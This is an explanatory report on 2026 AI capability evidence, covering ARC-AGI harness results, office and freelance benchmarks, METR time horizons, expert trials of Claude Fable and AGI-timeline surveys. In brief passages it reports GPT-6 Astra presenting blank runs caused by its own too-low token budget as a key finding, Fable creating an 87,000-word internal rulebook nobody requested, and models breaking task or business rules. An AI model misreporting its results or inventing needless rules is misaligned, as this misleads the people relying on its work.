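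On December 4, ARC Prize announced the results of its annual contest, in which entries must run offline and so can't use a company's model over the internet. Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%, the target for the grand prize. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. These results show that strong performance no longer requires a leading company's model. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because the teams built their systems for the contest.

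### What each harness keeps

A game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness determines what the model receives before each one. ARC Prize's standard harness supplies everything needed to solve the game, but it carries forward only the reasoning that the model wrote down in its notes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, the adapter has it summarized, which is called compaction.

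ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The figures in brackets are the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
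| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The 99.9% is the best of six adapter runs, but the other five were very close. The effort level makes a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter, which costs less at every level. In the cases Astra solved with both setups, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% less text, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

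OpenAI argues that the lower score understates the model's ability. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning for the next step, and they work the same way in ChatGPT. A harness that removes the reasoning tests them under conditions that few customers will encounter. It also makes the comparison with people less fair, since the human testers had no scratch pad but could remember why they had made their last move.

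ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Deciding what is worth writing down is also a real skill, which people need whenever they hand a job to a colleague or return to one after a vacation. A model that loses a third of its score when it has to rely on its own notes hasn't mastered that skill.

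Constantin makes a stronger claim, that the high score was due to the adapter rather than the model. Her best evidence is the top row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. That result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. If "none" means that the model did no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and the improvement must have come from something else, such as a fuller record of the game.

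But keeping a record isn't enough to solve a game. In July, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two advantages, preserved reasoning and compaction, and it scored only 38.3% on the public games, which had been easier for it than the semi-private ones. Astra got nearly everything right on the semi-private games. Most of the difference must come from the model. The adapter let Astra use an ability it already had, and would help a less able model less.

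The harness built by Zeng and colleagues contributes more to the model's scores, because it supplies a method, writing out the rules and testing them, as well as a memory. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 95.35% on the public games. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which accounts for part of the increase. Astra later built similar rule-based models of the games without this harness. In one game its notes listed which bars to lengthen or shorten, and in what order.

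Chollet draws roughly this line. In his response to OpenAI's July results, reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, if testers report them along with the cost. Some cases fall in between. NVIDIA wanted to test its AVO system as a general-purpose agent and avoided adding a layer to model the games' rules, but it took several elements of the interface from VISTA, another system for playing the games.

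ARC Prize now publishes both the standard score and the adapter score. The adapter score is the better guide for a company choosing a product, since its employees will use the model with those features on. The standard score is more informative about jobs where the record is incomplete, or where one system has to take over from another with only a short note.

### What a perfect score leaves out

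ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra's score came close to perfect. It calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization, but on a test with a narrow scope.

The games have also become more familiar. In March, models had not encountered anything quite like them, but by September developers had had five months to study the public ones. If developers trained models on similar games, the scores partly reflect practice at this type of game, and we can't tell how much from the scores alone. A new format would give better evidence, particularly if ARC Prize tests existing models on it before anyone can prepare. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will include tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

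OpenAI cites a run by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial video game played with cards that came out after the model's training data ended. The game is more complicated than a grid of colored cells, but it is a sequel, its cards have their effects printed on them, and the web is full of advice about the original, so the model had much less to discover for itself.

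In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Astra impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra builds them. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to perform best in areas where a program can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

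Marcus would like to see Astra attempt the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, producing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, learning almost any new video game within hours, and turning published proofs into a form a computer can check. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

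That is now open to dispute for the video games and the proofs. Astra learned dozens of levels of unfamiliar games, and the Riemann proof is in a form that a computer has checked. But both tasks are broader than this, since a model would have to handle almost any game, including large commercial ones, and arbitrary proofs from the literature rather than one it helped to create. The bet usefully complements ARC-AGI because its tasks are so different that practice at one format would not be enough to win it. Its weakness is that several of the tasks, such as the prize-worthy book, depend on the judges' taste.

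ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what makes unfamiliar work hard for people. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one careful experiment can settle a question. In sales, by contrast, the same offer may get opposite replies from two customers. The goal of a game is hidden at first, but it never changes, and the player advances to the next level after reaching it. Nothing in the game changes until the player moves, and a mistake usually means only a few extra actions, while a mistake in sales can lose a client.

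Learning in these games is also temporary. Whatever Astra learned about the patrols in tu93 is lost in the next game unless the harness passes it on.

The games also do not test whether a model understands what another person wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. This is one reviewer's judgment, but it concerns the same model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That model also fell short of the standard for employees when Hong gave it real tasks from Epoch AI.

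## Performance on real work

Games and puzzles leave out clients, company rules and vague instructions, so researchers also test AI on paid work. Its best results are very strong. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In software, leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

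### Four tests of office and freelance work

Models have done worst on the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. Because the professional's work is the standard, the human baseline is 100% by definition.

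The top score rose from 2.5% at the launch to 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That is an increase from 6 projects to about 39. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the current figure is probably higher.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on routine office work, with tasks based on patterns from Zapier, a company whose software connects other companies' apps. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging tool. The agent has to find the right commands, follow a policy document and enter correct data in each system. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a private version with 657 tasks in 40 simulated apps and scores models by the share of objectives they complete without breaking any of the rules. Claude Fable 5 led in July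 with 48.6%.

By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%. It completed 94% of the objectives if violations of business rules are ignored, so roughly 15 of the 21 points it lost came from breaking those rules and only 6 from failing to do the work. The test has no human baseline, and a busy office worker might break some of the rules too. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is stricter and counts a task only if every record is correct at the end.

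OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) describes 108 workflows that take people a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. By June 2026, gentic.news counted about ten models above the human baseline of 72.4% on that first version. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the new version, but this isn't comparable to the earlier baseline because the new tasks are so much longer.

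Astra's 72.6% could be either of two measures. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that each task has about 27 checkpoints, and that the leaderboard reports both the share of tasks where every checkpoint passes and the average share of checkpoints passed. If Astra's score is the average, it finished considerably fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that even top agents finished almost none of the longest workflows. They repeated earlier work, missed updates or followed outdated plans. That finding may predate Astra.

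The fourth test, OpenAI's GDPval, has models produce professional deliverables, such as documents and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations in nine industries. In the original version, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. That December, the company reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. Those figures are a year old. Artificial Analysis runs a newer version that compares models with one another and rates them using Elo, the system used in chess. The ratings show which model does better work, but not whether a client would accept that work.

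Fable 5's performance depends heavily on the choice of test. In July it scored 48.6% on AutomationBench, which covers office automation, and 16.1% on freelance projects. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since AutomationBench gives credit for each objective while a freelance project passes or fails as a whole. The freelance projects are also longer, and some depend on taste.

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave much of real work untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job consists of finding out what the task is. The benchmarks also omit many work activities. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* found that GDPval had the widest coverage of the agent benchmarks it analyzed, at 47.8%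 of work activities, and that all of them together covered 56.5%.

### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This measure is based on how long tasks take people, not the model, which is usually several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. The model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve has the form

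p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t / h)ᵇ has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, for example, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that b is about 0.81, and the rest of the curve can be calculated from them.

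| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Some short tasks are hard for a model and some long ones are easy, so GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and its 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The curve that gives these two horizons also gives a 99% horizon of only half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but the calculation shows why a model with a long 50% horizon can still be a poor choice for work that has to be right every time.

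A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its performance therefore varied both between tasks and between attempts at the same task, even though the tasks were in one field and of similar length.

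Horizons have grown a great deal since GPT-5 was released in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators counted runs in which the model broke the rules of the task.

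The 50% horizon of the best models on METR's software tasks is therefore probably more than two working days, but nobody knows exactly how long it is. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

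Two reanalyses examined how reliable time horizon estimates are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Comparisons between two models are more reliable than claims that a model can do "a 12-hour job".

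### Horizons outside the test

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different levels. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of days in one field may have a horizon of minutes in another.

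The tasks AI agents can complete are shorter in real jobs than in tests, even within software. METR's test tasks come with complete instructions and a program that can check the result. The people METR times are new to the project, so, like new contractors, they take longer than an experienced employee would. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

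*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's records of its own research, that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That rate implies a 50% horizon of about three hours or slightly less, compared with more than 16 hours on METR's software suite. Results also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

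Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons and finds an even larger gap. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from Epoch's capability index, not measured directly by METR. Still, METR's warnings about clean tasks give reason to expect a large gap in this direction.

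### The arithmetic of weak steps

Long jobs are hard partly because they contain many steps. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If one of those steps had a much lower chance of success, the chance of finishing would fall sharply.

| Ten-step job | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
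|---|---|
| All steps at 95% | 60% |
| Nine steps at 95%, one at 30% | 19% |
| Nine steps at 100%, one at 30% | 30% |
| All steps at 95%, with half of all errors noticed and one retry | 77% |

In the third row, perfecting the other nine steps raises the total only to 30%, the success rate of the weak step. Raising the weak step from 30% to 95% would raise the total from 19% to 60%. In the last row, an agent that catches half its errors and retries those steps gains 17 percentage points without getting any better at the steps themselves.

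Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, makes the same argument about bottlenecks in *The Shape of AI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, where he writes that "a system is only as functional as its worst components". His example is a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of the medical evidence on a question. The work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to finish the job because of them.

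In this example, a bottleneck prevented full automation, but partial automation still saved most of the labor because a person could take over the weak step. The weakest step limits the whole task only when nobody else can do it or nobody notices that it has failed.

Mollick also expects progress to come in sudden jumps. AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding a system back, and when they fix it, every task that depended on it improves at once. In his example of making slide decks, models could already summarize a book well, but they had to write code to draw each slide, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator was good enough, its AI could make each slide as a picture. Other bottlenecks don't depend on AI's ability. AI may find promising drugs ten times faster, but clinical trials still need patients and time.

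Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick discusses, thinks this unevenness will hardly matter, because AI is improving quickly while human ability stays about the same. An AI that is relatively bad at something could still be better at it than any person. Mollick replies that some gaps, such as the lack of lasting memory, may be harder to close than companies expect.

Google's experience suggests that bottlenecks are still common in software. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI could be fairly reliable at each step and still produce such a figure. If a change had ten steps and AI managed each without help 81% of the time, only 12% of changes would need no human. A change counts toward the 88% whether a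 person gave one sentence of guidance or spent a day rewriting the code, so the figure doesn't measure how much labor AI saves.

### One expert's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Mollick tried Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on hard tasks from several fields before its release (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He concluded that it is almost AGI, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people.

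One task was to turn a small USB keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys into a game console. Mollick could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to color the keys and read input from the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before launching the business, so the trial shows only that Fable can plan one.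 Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

The third task was to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. Fable built a website covering 35 major works, with notes from Auden's published criticism, and Mollick found no major factual errors. The first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

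A fourth, stranger case comes from 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article about the trials. Fable led a team of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The worlds were uneven in quality and the agents kept repeating one another's ideas, so Mollick told Fable to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. A few days later, he sent other agents to check on the work, and they found that Fable had set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. The article also mentions a research paper on entrepreneurship that, on a first reading, exceeded what Mollick expects of a second-year doctoral student.

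These cases come from one expert, Mollick, who chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and gave no human the same assignments. He also can't always tell whether a failure came from the model or from his own instructions. For example, "polish" is a vague word, and a human team might also have responded to it with too many meetings. The successes are more informative than the failures in one respect, because a single working console proves that the model can build one, while a single dull website doesn't show how often the model makes dull websites.

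### Have the gaps moved to judgment?

Mollick thinks that the unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and now lies mainly in taste and judgment. METR's new tests partly support him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their results on tasks that a program can check kept improving.

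Epoch found a similar pattern when it tested models on its own work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by its standards for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable, for example, produced a cluttered chart despite having many samples of Epoch's graphic style. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. They had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

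One of Astra's failures is hard to classify because it combined a simple error with poor judgment. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher might also have set the limit too low, but would probably have noticed the mistake when a fifth of the results were blank.

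Other evidence suggests that models still lack more than judgment. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* found in August that Fable still couldn't count fingers, and Kelly and colleagues found many errors of this kind when they tested November's models with their exam. In office automation, Gemini 4 Neon lost points mostly for breaking rules, and following rules depends more on care than on taste. Programs can check much of the work in software engineering, yet *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra did badly in this field despite coming first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields.

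A change in the mix of errors can also look like a new weakness. Suppose an older model fails on 30 out of 100 reports because of simple errors and 10 because of poor judgment, while a newer one fails on 2 and 8. Poor judgment now accounts for 80% of the failures instead of 25%, although the newer model's judgment is slightly better. Mollick's impression could be accurate for the work he sees and still be weak evidence of whether judgment is improving.

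The evidence so far supports a weaker claim, that simple errors have become rarer in text and code and that poor judgment is now a more common reason for rejecting long pieces of work. A company could test this by having reviewers record why they send back each piece of AI work. If most of the reasons were wrong figures, misread images or ignored rules, the claim would be false. The claim would also be much weaker if the poor choices disappeared when the instructions included everything an experienced colleague already knows, because the model would have lacked information rather than judgment.

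## Surveys of experts on when AI will become general

Researchers usually ask experts whether AI's current weaknesses will remain in ten years, because a company's records of why its reviewers reject AI work only cover the weaknesses it has now. Their forecasts of when AI will become general range from 2027 to the twenty-second century, partly because experts disagree and partly because "general" has several meanings. It can mean matching a typical person at most work, having no weak areas, or working cheaply enough for employers to replace people. A system with a savant profile could match a typical person at most work decades before it had no weak areas.

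### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times with almost identical questions. It writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues. The first two surveys covered two venues, and those since 2023 have covered six. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project contacted about 20,000 authors that October and offered them $50 each. Of those with working addresses, 15% responded.

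The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge what is feasible rather than what companies will adopt. The definition sets a minimum level of ability for every task and, because it includes cost, also tests whether machines could replace workers economically. But "machines" is plural, so a large collection of narrow systems could meet the definition.

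| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of automating all occupations by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2023 forecast also put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

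The fourth survey, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results. Its full title includes the phrase "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the trend toward earlier dates apparently continued. Even this survey predates the reasoning models of 2025 and the mathematical results of 2026.

A response rate of 15% leaves room for bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The project also looked up people who hadn't responded and found that researchers who were undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part.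 These researchers expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Authors with over 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. None of this suggests that the survey's date is off by decades, though the wording of the questions can shift it by that much.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents a question about the "full automation of labor" instead. Full automation arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. It shouldn't come later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better could also do every job. Yet in the combined forecast, it came 69 years later. The two questions received 1,714 and 774 answers from randomly assigned respondents, so chance can't explain such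 a gap. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, therefore calls the survey "full of contradictions".

The most likely explanation for the gap is that "task" and "occupation" bring different things to mind. An AI researcher who reads "every task" may think of benchmark tasks, such as translating or writing a program. "Every occupation" suggests nurses, plumbers and diplomats, whose work includes much that nobody has turned into a test. If so, the 2047 date is too early by the respondents' own standards, because they overlooked some of the hardest tasks. But people who imagine a whole job may also find it hard to picture any machine doing it, which would make 2116 too late.

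The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers.

| Probability of HLMI | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
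|---|---|---|
| 10% | in 5 years | in 10 years |
| 30% | (not asked) | in 20 years |
| 50% | in 20 years | in 40 years |
| 90% | in 50 years | (not asked) |

People who had to name a year put a 50% chance at 2043, while those who had to name a probability put it at 2063. Both groups were random samples of the same population, so the 20-year difference comes from the form of the question alone. AI Impacts combines the two groups' answers to get its published date of 2047.

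To do that, it first turns each person's three answers into a smooth curve, F(t), which gives the probability that HLMI exists by year t. It then averages the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t).

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 2%, 30% and 95% for 2047. The average is 42% and the median is 30%, so the two methods would give different dates from the same opinions. Averaging the years themselves would be much worse, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

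Fitting the curves causes smaller errors. AI Impacts uses a type of curve with two adjustable numbers, which can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance by a certain year, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that better-fitting curves hardly changed the overall result.

Adamczewski also treated the two questions as two wordings of one and used medians throughout. The combined forecast is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It uses all the answers, whereas news reports had mostly quoted only the earlier date. But 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible answers, and few respondents may hold that view. Adamczewski has little confidence that medians are an improvement, and recommends reporting a range instead of a single year.

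A single year also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Many were almost certain that all occupations would be automated by 2080 or 2100, and many were almost certain that they wouldn't be. A date like 2116 may therefore fall between two opposing groups of experts.

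### Doubts about the method

A March 2025 report by the presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, drew on a survey of 475 people, of whom 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America. AAAI asked them about methods rather than dates, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI).

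Someone could expect AGI by 2030 from a new method and still be in the 76%, so the figure is not a forecast that AGI is far away, though people often quote it as one. The statement also leaves open what AGI is and what counts as a current approach. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards was only becoming a standard stage of training in 2025, and the harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning came later still. The progress of 2026 supports the majority's view if these count as new methods. It is evidence against that view if they count as current approaches, though not proof, because AI still has the gaps in vision, judgment and lasting memory described in earlier sections.

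The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, draws on a smaller group of experts, appointing a new panel every five years to write a report. One of its standing questions is about the prospects for more general AI. The 2021 panel classed all the leading applications of the time as narrow and considered the field still far from fully general systems. It used "general" to mean having the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence, which has more to do with learning new things than with average performance or replacing workers.

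The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out in 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its twelve main conclusions, none of which gives a date for AGI. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but says scaling is running into limits on data and computing power, which shifts the frontier toward models that reason for longer. It also says AI is already changing creative work, mathematics and software, all once thought beyond its reach. Few people predicted this in 2021, and the panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. That warning is reasonable, but we can't use it to predict which gaps will close.

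### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks the same people new questions each month and sometimes repeats old ones. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Because LEAP keeps the same panel, a change in the answers shows that people have changed their minds, whereas a change in the AI Impacts surveys may only mean that different people responded.

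Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that does better than 90% of professionals, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This definition nearly sets a minimum level of ability for all office work, but a system could meet it and still be poor at a tenth of the tasks in every job, or cost more than the person it matched. If those tasks included dealing with clients, a company might still need a person in every job.

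The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens at all gives rough overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which reach 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median year if it happens is 2047.

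The panel's best-known forecast for 2030 has a more serious problem. The institute described three scenarios and first reported that the average expert gave the "rapid" one a 23% chance and the "slow" one 28%. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any software engineer. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid would answer 25%, even if they believe a majority never will. The 23% is therefore a forecast of opinion in 2030 and can't be converted into a probability that the rapid scenario will happen. The institute later corrected its wording.

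The scenarios also bundle unrelated skills. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. If in 2030 AI outcompeted every programmer but no robot could reliably load a dishwasher, the panelists would have to decide which scenario matched best, and readers could learn little about that combination from their votes.

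For 2040, the panel forecast how important AI will be, not how capable. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will be as important as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, a 24% chance that it will be as important as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be as important as the rise of humans. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the expected level of importance rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. AI could reach any of these levels while its abilities are still uneven, since electricity transformed the economy without being intelligent.

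Experts' forecasts again varied widely around the average. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%.

### Company leaders, forecasters and sceptics

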